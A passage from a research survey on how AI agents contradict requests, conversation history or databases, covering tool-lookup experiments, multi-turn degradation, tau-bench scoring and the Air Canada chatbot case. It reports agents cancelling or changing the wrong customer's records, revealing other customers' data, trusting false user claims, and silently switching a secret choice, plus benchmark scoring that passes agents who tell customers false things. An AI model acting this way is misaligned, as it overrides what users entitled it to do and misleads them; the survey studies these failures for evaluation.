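|α(w) − α(w′)| ≤ TV(P, P′)

P and P′ are probability distributions over the sequence of everything the agent reads and does up to its first question or action. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between P and P′ in the probability of any set of these sequences. The sequences in which the agent acted without asking are one such set, so the probability that it acted without asking differs by at most TV between P and P′.

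Suppose some users have one matching reservation and others have two. If the search always returns only the first match, and every other lookup gives the same results for both groups, the distance between them is zero. An agent that acts for 95% of users with one match will therefore act for 95% of users with two. It can protect the second group from a wrong choice of reservation only by questioning everyone. Extra instructions don't help it distinguish the groups, because they reduce how often it acts by the same amount in both.

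### Listed, counted and hidden records

Zhao and colleagues tested this with 16 kinds of request for an irreversible action, such as cancelling a reservation, and varied what the search returned. The system prompt only described the agent's role. The 36 "earlier" agents were models from many vendors, and each ran 80 times per type of search. The researchers tested the newest Claude and GPT models on some of the searches.

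| Search result | Matching records | Earlier agents, runs with the action (%) | Claude Opus 5.5 (%) | GPT-6.1 sol (%) | GPT-6 astra (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the only match | 1 | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| first match alone | 2 | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| first match, with a note that others may exist | 2 | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| one match and a count of two | 2 | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both matches | 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

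With two matching records, the earlier agents acted in 54% of runs when the search counted the second without listing it, and in 20% when it listed both. The request and the number of matching records stayed the same, so the difference is good evidence that the search result itself matters. The newest models acted in neither case. But when nothing indicated a second record, they acted almost as often as when only one record matched, as the bound predicts for searches that look the same.

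Most of the earlier agents had understood the count. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, always answered "two" when the researchers asked it separately how many records matched, yet it still acted in every run that included the count. Similarly, the models that encoded a correct pairing in their activations didn't use it, although here the evidence comes from the agents' own answers.

Agents could also open the second record with another search. When they did, they went on to act in 8% of runs, compared with 74% when they didn't. The agents chose whether to look, so part of this gap may be because some are more careful than others. The same pattern appeared within a single model, gpt-oss-120b. With more reasoning effort, it opened the second record in 95% of runs instead of 8%, and acted in 3% instead of 95%.

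When the database returned the number of matching records, adding an instruction to ask the user whenever several records fit reduced how often agents acted from 54% to 9%. But 16 of the 36 agents then acted in at most a quarter of runs even when only one record fit.

### False claims by the user

In a second family of tasks, the user makes a false claim about the database. One user says, "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty," but the folder's record gives an item count of 1. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues repeated these tasks without the user's claim. They also added a false claim to the earlier tasks. For example, the user who wanted a flight cancelled insisted that there was only one such reservation.

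| Task | Runs with the action, no claim (%) | Runs with the action, false claim (%) |
|---|---|---|
| delete a folder that contains one item | 67 | 28 |
| cancel a reservation when the search counts two | 65 | 78 |

Each row covers all 16 tasks in its family, but only the earlier agents that act reliably when there is no problem (27 for the folder tasks and 18 for the reservation tasks). Agents were much less likely to delete the folder when the user falsely claimed it was empty, whereas a true claim raised the deletion rate from 83% to 95%, so they were evidently comparing the user's words with the record. Deleting the folder when the user has said nothing about its contents isn't necessarily a mistake, so the left column doesn't measure errors in these tasks.

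In the reservation tasks, the false claim had the opposite effect. In an extreme case, GLM-4.7 opened the second reservation in 79% of runs and acted in 9% without the claim. When the user said there was only one reservation, it opened the second in 5% of runs and acted in 95%. The average increase in acting is less certain than the decrease in the folder tasks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 24 points, and across all 31 agents that ran both task families the increase was 7 points, which could be due to chance.

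Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents check a claim about the record they are about to change but trust a claim about any other record unless they can see that record. The two families of tasks also differ in their wording, subjects and consequences, so this is only one possible explanation. It doesn't apply to the newest models, which never acted on a false claim in either family.

### A second customer with the same name

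Zhao and colleagues tested whether hidden records cause harm in longer conversations by changing the shop in tau-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The shop's agent can look up customers by name and zip code with a tool that returns the first match. This flaw has no effect in the original data because no two of the 500 customers share both details. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks.

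When the added customer came first in the database, 13 earlier agents changed that person's records or used their payment method in 23% of conversations. They completed 10% of the tasks, down from 65% when the database held one customer. When the added customer came second, the agents made no such errors and completed 67% of the tasks. Only the order of the two customers differed between these two tests, so it accounts for the errors and the drop in completed tasks.

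The newest models did little better. Claude Opus 5.5 changed or used the wrong account in 11 of 40 conversations, and GPT-6.1 sol did so in 7 of 40. When the lookup returned both customers, neither model made this mistake.

Zhao and colleagues then compared several lookups with a simulated customer who could give a street address when asked. The results for the 13 earlier agents are:

| Lookup | Wrong account changed or used (%) | Other customer's data revealed (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
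|---|---|---|---|
| only one such customer exists | – | – | 66.0 |
| first match | 12.9 | 46.0 | 38.4 |
| both matches | 4.2 | 30.1 | 54.9 |
| both matches, house number partly hidden | 0.9 | 7.6 | 64.5 |
| no account until the street matches | 0 | 0 | 66.5 |

Where the order of the customers could matter, the figures average both orders, so they show only about half the harm the first-match lookup caused when the wrong customer came first. Listing both matches prevented most wrong changes, but agents then read both profiles and often repeated details from the wrong one. Partly hiding the house number caused another leak, because agents read the street names aloud to find out which customer they were talking to. They named the other customer's street in 64% of the conversations where this could be checked.

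The last lookup returns no account until the customer's street matches one. Its two zeros follow from the design, provided that the customer knows the street and tells the truth. The lookup didn't reduce the number of completed tasks, which is the useful finding.

Lookups that return only the first of several matching records seem to be rare. Zhao and colleagues examined 418 lookup tools and found four clear cases, three of them in benchmarks. Tools more often cut off a long list without indicating that there is more. This was true of 85 (40%) of the tools in public servers and toolkits that limit their results. In 73 of the 85, the underlying service had indicated that there were more records, but the tool dropped that information. Most of these tools return at least ten records, so they would show both customers in a case like this. The 23% is therefore the risk in an unusual situation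 rather than an estimate for agents in general.

### Wrong actions and wrong sentences

An agent can do the wrong thing without saying anything false. Suppose it cancels the wrong Sophia Silva's flight and reports that it has cancelled a reservation in that name. The reply fits the words of the request and agrees with the database, which now lists the reservation as cancelled. A detector given only the conversation and the final database would find no contradiction of the request (QI), the conversation (HI) or the database (KBI). An agent can also make an unfounded claim without changing anything, as when it says "your table is booked" after a timeout.

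In the two main experiments, the 41% for failed searches is a percentage of sentences and the 54% for counted records is a percentage of actions, so comparing them doesn't show which problem is more common.

A wrong action can still lead to wrong sentences. In one of the altered tau-bench conversations, the agent told a customer that it had found her account, but the account belonged to another customer with the same name. When the added customer came first, agents revealed that person's data in 93% of conversations. The agents repeated the lookup's result accurately, and the model had no way to detect that the result was incomplete. It could only guard against the error by asking for another identifying detail. The contradiction began in the interface, and changing the lookup removed it without changing the model.

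When a system invents a restaurant after an empty search, the error is the model's rather than the interface's, because the model received the correct result and contradicted it. A better interface would help little, so the remedy must lie in the prompt, the model or a check on the reply. *SSCBench* (2026), a benchmark for evaluating fault-injection tests, points out that two runs can contain the same fault and end in the same outcome even though only one agent had access to evidence that could reveal the fault. To tell model errors from interface errors, an evaluator has to check what the tools had returned by the time the agent replied.

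## Experiments on consistency across turns

Suppose a user asks an assistant for an Italian restaurant and later says that there will be six people. If nobody had mentioned the party size before, the assistant may have assumed two and must now drop that guess. If the user had earlier said "four", the assistant must replace a detail that was correct until then. An assistant that keeps the old number contradicts the conversation in both cases, but researchers have studied the first case far more than the second.

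### One request over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models do when a user reveals a request one piece at a time. They split 600 instructions from existing tests into pieces. One example, from the version published in 2026, is a request for function calls that play 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5. In the split version, the user first asks for a 35-minute playlist, then names the artists in separate turns, and finally gives the minutes for each. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

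Fifteen models attempted each task ten times in each of three settings, which made more than 200,000 conversations. In one setting the model got the original instruction, and in another it got all the pieces as a list in a single message, to check whether the rewording did any harm. Averaged over the models, the scores on the four tasks with right or wrong answers were:

| Task | Original instruction (%) | All pieces in one message (%) | One piece per turn (%) |
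|---|---|---|---|
| database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| function calls | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Python code | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| school mathematics | 87 | 86 | 60 |

Scores fell sharply on database queries and function calls, the tasks most like booking. Over all six tasks, which also included captions for tables and summaries of documents, models lost 39% of their original score on average. The paper also describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which would be a loss of only 28%. Scores fell even though the scoring favoured the long conversations by counting the best answer from any turn.

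Laban and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. They define aptitude A and unreliability U from the scores of the ten runs on each instruction:

A = 90th percentile,  U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability, the gap between good and bad runs, rose by 112% to about 50 points. The paper concludes that models mostly lose reliability rather than ability. On tasks with only right or wrong answers, however, the definitions almost guarantee this result. The 90th percentile of ten runs is 100 as long as two of them succeed, so a model that drops from ten successes to two loses no aptitude by this measure. The result does mean that a model can often still do the task, and that two customers with the same request may get different outcomes. Removing the randomness from the model's choice of words didn't solve the problem. At the lowest randomness setting,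 GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 with the original instruction and still about 30 when the instruction was given one piece per turn.

### Assumptions that outlast their usefulness

According to Laban and colleagues, models fill in missing details with guesses, answer too early and then rely too heavily on their own answers. In the code and mathematics tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. But other factors, such as the type of problem, may affect both when a model answers and how well it scores. The researchers couldn't make this comparison for database queries and function calls, because models usually attempted an answer in the first turn.

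Another test gives stronger evidence that the earlier conversation does harm. It used the four tasks in the table above.

| Setting | GPT-4o-mini (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| all pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| one piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| one piece per turn, then a final message that repeats them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| one piece per turn, with every message repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |

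In the third row, as in the first, the last message contains everything the model needs, yet the scores are 14 to 18 points lower. Something in the earlier turns must have misled the models, perhaps their own premature answers or the user's incomplete messages.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, separated these two possibilities. They took finished conversations, replaced every earlier assistant reply with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write its final answer again. If the model's own guesses were the problem, its answers should improve.

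Scores improved by only 2.7 points on average, about a seventh of the 18.6 points that the five models lost when the request came in pieces. The change varied widely by task, however. Scores for function calls rose by 22 points, and all five models benefited. Scores for code fell by 13 points, presumably because a half-finished program is useful to build on. Scores for database queries rose by 3.6 points, which could be due to chance. On tasks with right or wrong answers, 51% of the conversations that had failed now succeeded, but 15% of those that had succeeded now failed.

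The large gain for function calls fits the early-assumption explanation. An assistant that has already written a call for two people may copy the "2" into later calls. Another possible reason is that these tasks require several calls at once, but the evaluation covers only the final reply. A model that wrote the Taylor Swift call in an earlier turn may add only the Maroon 5 call at the end and be marked wrong. In a real application, the first call would already have run, so the model would be correct not to repeat it.

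Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. On average, 31.5% of the replacements in a conversation improved the outcome, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% made it worse. Replacing an early reply had almost the same effect as replacing a late one, so deleting the oldest turns would be a poor remedy. Because they chose conversations that had failed, some would have improved on a second try anyway. In a check on 40 conversations with one model, replacing a reply still raised the score by 8.5 points more than rerunning the rest of the conversation.

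Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, that models fail because they misunderstand what the user intends, not because they lack the ability to do the task. The two explanations overlap, since a model that assumes a table for two has also misunderstood an incomplete request. But the first suggests removing old guesses, while the second suggests clarifying the request.

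### Newer models and systems that search

The models in the 2025 experiment are now old. The committee that gave the paper an award at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, discussed this concern but judged the conclusions still relevant (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, 2026). In February 2026, The Decoder reported that Laban's team had rerun the experiment on newer models (*Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*). The average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

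Li and colleagues' tests from September 2026 also found a smaller but persistent loss. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, with relatively large losses on function calls and database queries. GPT-4o lost 19.3 points in these tests but about 28 in the original experiment, so part of the apparent progress comes from differences in the set-up.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, extended the method to systems that look up evidence before they answer. They split 750 questions that require several facts across multiple messages, and tested ten models with seven retrieval methods. The average score fell by 11.7% when the search used all of the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one. Similarly, a booking assistant that searches using only the latest message, "there will be six of us", leaves out the cuisine and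 day the user gave earlier.

Better searching would not remove the whole loss, because answers in the split conversations scored 11.6 points lower even when the system found all the supporting passages in both settings. The effect also varied by model. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores but lost 5.4 points on average, while Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, lost only 0.7.

In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score dropped from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third. A lower score in later turns doesn't always mean that a model has become inconsistent, because follow-up questions may be harder than first questions. The experiments with split requests avoid this problem because the task is the same in both settings.

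Unlike in booking dialogues, the user in the simulated conversations never misunderstands anything and always supplies every detail in the end. In the database task, the model has a description of the tables but never sees query results, which could reveal its mistakes. A booking agent that searches too early for a table for two gets real records back, and a booking function that requires a party size may prompt it to ask. The 52-point loss on database queries is therefore not an estimate of how much such agents would lose.

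### A secret choice

An assistant can also change an earlier choice without saying so. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* with a version of twenty questions. They gave a model ten numbers or words and told it to pick one secretly. A second model then asked yes-or-no questions to identify it.

After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the model in the copy which item it had chosen, and then discarded the copy so that the question never appeared in the game itself. This let them distinguish two kinds of inconsistency. If a model answers that its number is above 50 and later that it is below 40, it openly contradicts itself. If it has answered only that its number is even, and names 38 in one copy and 84 in the next, it has silently switched to another number that still fits its answers in the game.

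| Model | Numbers: turns with a changed choice (%) | Numbers: games with an open contradiction (%) | Words: turns with a changed choice (%) | Words: games with an open contradiction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.4 | 0 | 22.6 | 0 |
| Seed-1.6 | 17.4 | 42.9 | 11.3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.5 | 81.0 | 37.7 | 41.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 12.3 | 2.9 |

GPT-4o changed its choice at least once in every game but never openly contradicted itself, so a detector that reads only the conversation would have missed these changes. Letting the models reason first had no consistent effect on drift. With reasoning, DeepSeek changed its number more often (54.3% of turns) but openly contradicted itself in fewer games (28.6%).

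Training also affected the two problems differently. Luo and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-14B to keep its probabilities for the ten numbers close to those at the first check. The share of turns in which the model changed its number fell from 36.8% to 14.0%, but every game still contained an open contradiction. Ordinary training on the answers to the checks reduced the share of games with an open contradiction from 100% to 14.3%, but the model still changed its number in 31.6% of turns.

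Judging by the percentages, each model played only about 21 number games, and many games shared their opening turns, so small differences between models mean little. The models also probably never made a choice at all. The conversation doesn't record one, and a model can answer every question correctly without one, as long as at least one item still fits its answers. Claude named a different number at every check, which looks more like choosing again each time than gradually departing from an earlier choice. Luo and colleagues report that models keep to their choice when the conversation states it.

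A booking assistant can commit to a restaurant without naming it. Suppose a user asks whether there is an Italian restaurant with parking, then whether it is near the station, and the assistant says yes both times. If each answer was based on a different restaurant, the contradiction appears only when the assistant has to give a name.

### Writing the commitment down

The restaurant finder that Wen and colleagues built in 2016 avoids this problem by keeping its chosen restaurant in the program's memory, and its tracker similarly stores what the user wants. In simplified form, the value v of a slot s after turn t is

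vₜ(s) = the value the user gives in turn t, or vₜ₋₁(s) if the user gives none

If the user says "four" in turn two and "six" in turn six, the stored party size stays four through turn five and then changes to six. If the assistant guesses two, that guess enters the record only if the program adds it.

Such a record can do more than remind the model of what the user said. When every message repeated the earlier ones, GPT-4o recovered only 18% of what it had lost in the split conversations, but its old answers were still in view. A program can use the record to give the model the current values without those answers. This is closer to the setting with all pieces in one message, where GPT-4o scored 90.9%. Handa and Azad's results are consistent with this. Three of their retrieval methods first extract names or keywords from the user's words, much as a tracker extracts slot values. Repeating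 the earlier messages could restore the full single-message score for these methods, but only part of it for the others.

A stored tool result records facts about the world rather than the user's wishes. If the search returned a row for Prezzo with parking but no station nearby, the second "yes" about the same restaurant would contradict text that the model can read and a program can check.

Neither record guarantees a correct reply. A model may misread the row, especially when a lot of other text separates it from the question. A tracker that misses the change in turn six will keep the party at four for the rest of the conversation. This error is consistent, so a developer can find it more easily than a choice that changes from turn to turn.

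### Confusing the speakers

Earlier chat systems often contradicted themselves when users asked about something the systems had just said. Sato and colleagues compared the kinds of turn that came before a contradiction in their 2024 collection of replies from eight such systems.

| The user's turn | Contradictory replies out of eight, with this feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| a yes-or-no question worded as a statement | 2.77 | 2.41 |
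| a question containing "how" | 2.60 | 2.39 |
| a factual statement alongside the question | 2.49 | 2.36 |

The differences are small but statistically significant. Sato and colleagues suspect that factual statements lead to contradictions because the systems confuse the user's statements with their own. In one example, the first speaker photographed snow at the weekend, and the second says they had only rain. When the second speaker asks about the weekend, a system called Plato-2, replying as the first speaker, says it was good to enjoy "the cold rain".

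For each question, the researchers generated many candidate replies and kept one that a detector rated as likely to be contradictory, so these figures don't show how often the systems contradicted themselves in normal use. Even with this selection, only 113 of the 3,798 ChatGPT replies in the collection (3%) were contradictory, compared with 58% for Blenderbot 2. The problem was therefore already much rarer in ChatGPT, the strongest system of the time.

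In a booking dialogue, the same confusion could lead the assistant to treat a user's belief as fact. A user says, "I think Prezzo has a big table by the window," and two turns later the assistant promises that table. The reply agrees with the conversation, but nothing in the database supports it. Current agents can make a related mistake even if they correctly track who said what, as when Zhao and colleagues' agents accepted a user's false claim that there was only one reservation. Recording the source of each statement would help with both mistakes.

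### Updates and contradictions

None of these experiments tests a user who changes the party size from four to six. Laban and colleagues exclude such changes by design, because they require that the pieces after the first mean the same in any order, and changing from four to six is a different request from changing from six to four. According to The Decoder, Laban suspects that users who change their minds would cause larger losses.

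To judge such a conversation, one has to know which details the user can change. The user decides the party size and the day, while the database determines which tables are free. Suppose the assistant said in turn four that Prezzo had a table for four on Friday at seven, and the user now says there will be six people.

| The assistant's reply in turn six | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "Prezzo can seat six at seven", after a new search confirms it | legitimate update |
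| "Prezzo has no table for six", after a new search | legitimate, since turn four concerned a table for four |
| "I'll book the table for four" | contradicts the current request (QI) |
| "I'll book for six on Saturday" | contradicts the day given earlier (HI) |
| "Prezzo can seat six", although a new search finds no such table | contradicts the database (KBI) |

If the assistant returns to "your table for four" in turn eight, the error is HI, because the change is part of the history by then. A detector that only looks for different numbers would also flag the correct reply in the first row.

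The database can also change during the conversation. If the assistant says at turn four that a table for four is available and another customer books it before turn six, "that table is no longer available" conflicts with the earlier reply, though both were true when written. CI-ToD's detectors cannot represent this change because they receive a single database table for the whole dialogue. An evaluator needs the result and time of each search, which also let it tell whether the assistant is reporting a change or correcting its own earlier mistake.

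## Simulated customers and deployed service agents

A booking agent reads and changes records during a conversation, but the experiments with split requests don't include this. Since 2024, researchers have tested agents on complete customer-service cases with a working database, using a language model to play the customer. A few wrong replies from companies' chatbots have also become public, usually because a customer complained. Both sources are closer to everyday use than most of the earlier experiments, but it is harder to tell from them why an agent made a particular mistake.

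### How tau-bench works

The best-known of these tests comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, created 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. (The name is usually written tau-bench and stands for tool, agent and user.) Each task has four components:

- a customer, played by a language model with private instructions about who it is and what it wants
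- a written policy for the agent, with rules on matters such as returns and baggage
- tools with which the agent can look up and change records
- a database, which the agent can reach only through the tools

One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, so the agent should refund the bottle to her credit card and tell her both figures.

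The score for an attempt is

r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, in this case the strings "54.04" and "41.64". Each is 0 otherwise. Unlike with entity F1, an agent can add correct details without losing points, and it can ask its questions in any order.

### A correct database and a false message

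An agent can get full marks on this task and still mislead Mei Davis. For example, it could refund the bottle to her credit card and state both amounts correctly, but tell her the money will go to her gift card. The database is right and both strings are present, so r = 1, even though the last statement contradicts the database (KBI). An agent that made the return but swapped the two amounts when telling her about them would also pass. In a task with no required strings, what the agent says can lower the score only if it changes what the customer does next.

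False statements do sometimes have that effect. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failures by GPT-4o in the shop and found that a customer might cancel or exchange an item because the agent had given the wrong price. Wrong tool arguments and wrong information together made up 55% of the failures, wrong decisions about what to do 25%, and partly completed requests 19%. But the "wrong information" category includes omissions, such as a missing tracking number, so the breakdown doesn't give a rate of KBI.

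Later versions check more of the conversation. τ²-bench, released in 2025, counts a task as solved only if the final database is right and certain statements about the conversation are true (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026, *PolicyGuide*). Checking such statements usually requires a language model as judge, which makes errors of its own. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had professional annotators review errors that open models had flagged in transcripts from tau-bench and a coding test. The annotators agreed with the best judge about where the error was in roughly 88% of cases, but with its explanation in only 65%. They reviewed only flagged errors, so these figures don't show how many false statements the judges missed.

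### Succeeding in every attempt

A company needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If it succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts has a pass^1 of 6/8 = 0.75. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts, and in 15 of them all four are successes, so its pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

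Pass^k can distinguish between two agents with the same success rate. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others has a pass^1 and a pass^4 of 0.5. An agent with an even chance of solving each task also has a pass^1 of 0.5, but its pass^4 is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. In the shop, GPT-4o had a pass^1 of 61% and a pass^8 of just under 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some of them almost every time.

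GPT-5.4 shows a similar decline in Kang and colleagues' tests on τ²-bench, which adds a telephone company scenario where the customer also has to operate a device. Kang and colleagues also tried to improve the agent by turning each policy into a flow chart. Before the agent answers, a second copy of the model identifies which step the conversation has reached and reports what is missing to the agent.

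| Setting | pass^1 | pass^4 | pass^4 with the flow chart and second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| airline | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| shop | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| telephone company | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.61 |

The large gain for the telephone company, where the order of steps matters most, depended on both the flow chart and the second model. On 40 of these tasks, pass^4 was 0.25 for the plain agent, 0.33 with the flow chart in the agent's own instructions, 0.35 with a second model that had only the policy text, and 0.68 with the complete system. Ordinary program code stored the position in the flow chart between turns. The result agrees with the evidence that a written record of the user's wishes helps an agent stay consistent, although here the record concerns the company's procedure, and the score counts completed tasks rather than true replies.

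### Current scores and faulty tasks

The original tau-bench tasks are now close to solved. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for recent models on the English tasks and on its own Japanese version, which repairs faulty tasks.

| Model | English: airline (%) | English: shop (%) | English: telephone (%) | Japanese: airline (%) | Japanese: shop (%) | Japanese: telephone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
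| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | – | 90.7 | 84.5 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 84.7 | 83.0 | 90.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 87.3 | 80.7 | 98.2 | 89.3 | 81.6 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 28.7 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 24.0 | 6.7 | 33.6 |

These are averages over three attempts per task, so they correspond to pass^1. They aren't comparable with Kang and colleagues' figures, because the two groups used different models to simulate the customer and different software around the agent.

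Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and shop tasks were invalid. In some, the customer's instructions didn't specify which payment card to use, so an agent could fail by choosing a card other than the expected one. In one airline task, the expected total for a customer's upcoming flights included flights the customer had already cancelled, so an agent that correctly left them out would contradict the answer key but not the database.

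These faults matter more as agents improve. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19 of its 150 attempts at the English airline tasks, and 13 of those failures were on six faulty tasks. It succeeded in 95.1% of its attempts at the 41 tasks that needed no changes, compared with 27.8% at the six faulty ones.

The scoring program also had a flaw that favoured weak models. It treated an empty reply or a malformed tool call as a technical fault, repeated the attempt up to three times, and excluded it from the score if the fault persisted. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended half of its airline attempts with an empty reply and still scored 93.3%, more than GPT-5.6 Sol. When Yano and colleagues counted such attempts as failures, its score fell to 28.7%. The English scores in the table include this correction, which made little difference to the strongest models.

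The simulated customer can also cause failures. A language model attributed 43 of GLM-5.2's 85 failures on the Japanese version to the customer, 34 to the agent and 8 to the evaluation. By this count, the agent caused failures in about 4% of its 834 attempts, compared with an overall failure rate of 10%. The customer model follows its instructions less closely in Japanese than in English, so it probably causes a smaller share of failures in the original English version.

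Leaked test tasks can also distort results. *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard page at Princeton University, records that its maintainers removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's worked examples included tasks from the test.

### Searching hundreds of documents

Agents do much worse when they also have to find the rules. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, built a fictional bank with 698 documents on its products and procedures. A task requires an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls, and some tools are described only in the documents. The best agent, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 25.5% of attempts (pass^1), and no agent succeeded in all four attempts on more than 13.4% of tasks (pass^4).

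Scores have since doubled. In Sierra's May 2026 update, *τ-knowledge*, GPT-5.5 reached a pass^1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%. Even the top models on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which tracks newer models, fail about half of the time. Qwen3.8 Max scores 51.3%, Grok 4.6 scores 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 scores 50.5%.

Shi and colleagues gave agents exactly the documents they needed, to test how much of the difficulty came from searching. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, completing 39.7% of tasks, up from 24.7%. Searching therefore explains only part of the problem. Shen and colleagues also found that better retrieval didn't reliably lead to better replies.

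GPT-5.2 solved 32.7% of the tasks when its input contained only the necessary documents, but about 12% when it contained all 698. The necessary documents were present both times, so the irrelevant ones must have caused the drop, by making the input longer, by resembling the necessary ones, or both.

Language models also sorted the failed conversations into types. In about 23%, the agent searched inefficiently or made an unjustified assumption. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the question was about credit cards. In about 4%, the agent accepted the customer's claim without checking it. When one customer claimed that the bank had approved all the disputed payments, many agents credited the money even though a tool had just shown that a dispute was still under review. Some of Zhao and colleagues' agents likewise acted against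 the correct record they had in view when a customer falsely claimed to have only one reservation.

An agent's score on the banking tasks depends only on the final database. Sierra's announcement of the new tasks, *τ³-Bench*, presents this as an advantage over judging how convincing a conversation sounds. This scoring prevents a persuasive agent from doing well without completing the task, but an agent that credits the right account and then tells the customer the wrong interest rate still passes.

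The software around a model can also cause failures. In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) had AI systems build complete customer-service agents from a company's records and a client's requirements. Agents built by the best system, Claude Opus 5 with the coding tool Claude Code, passed 23.9% of the simulated conversations, while reference agents built by experts passed 82.2%. A failure may therefore come from missing instructions or a badly designed tool rather than from the model that writes the replies. For example, the customer with a duplicate name whom Zhao and colleagues added to tau-bench led to errors because of a badly designed tool.

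### Measuring reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, proposed twelve measures of how dependably an agent behaves. The measures cover whether it gets the same result each time, copes with small changes, can predict when it is likely to be wrong, and avoids serious harm. The researchers applied these measures to 15 models on a test of general assistants and on 26 of tau-bench's airline tasks. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

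They ran each task five times and measured the consistency of the outcome as

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A task that an agent solves in all five attempts scores 1, one that it solves in four scores 0.36, and one that it solves in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1. "Consistent" here means that repeated attempts have the same outcome, so an agent that gave every customer the same false address could be perfectly consistent while contradicting its database each time.

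Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Most models coped well when a fifth of their tool calls failed, but many did worse when Rabanser and colleagues merely reworded the instructions. The result for failed tools is compatible with the finding that agents invent records after a failed search, because the study measured whether the agent completed the task, which it can often do by trying again, not whether every statement along the way was true.

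They also used a language model to look for four kinds of violation in the airline conversations. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common in every model, ahead of unauthorised changes, missing identity checks and giving in to customers who tried to get around the policy. Newer models had far fewer violations overall. A wrong refund can result from a misread price, a misapplied rule or bad arithmetic, and the category doesn't distinguish between these causes.

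### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight after his grandmother's death. The chatbot suggested that he could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare retroactively, but employees later told him that the airline didn't allow this, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The chatbot's reply linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which contradicted the advice, as the law firm DWW explains in *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*.

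Moffatt applied for the refund less than a week after buying his ticket, and the airline refused. In February 2023 he sent it a screenshot of the conversation. The airline then admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", CTV News reported in *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*, but he still got no refund.

The tribunal found that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation by not taking reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. The lawyer Thompson (2024) reports that the tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, roughly the difference between the two fares. In the tribunal's view, the airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. According to Business Law Today, the tribunal also held that customers do not have to check one part of a website against another.

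If the linked page counts as the knowledge base, the reply is a clear case of KBI. It answered the question and didn't conflict with anything earlier in the conversation, so there is no sign of QI or HI.

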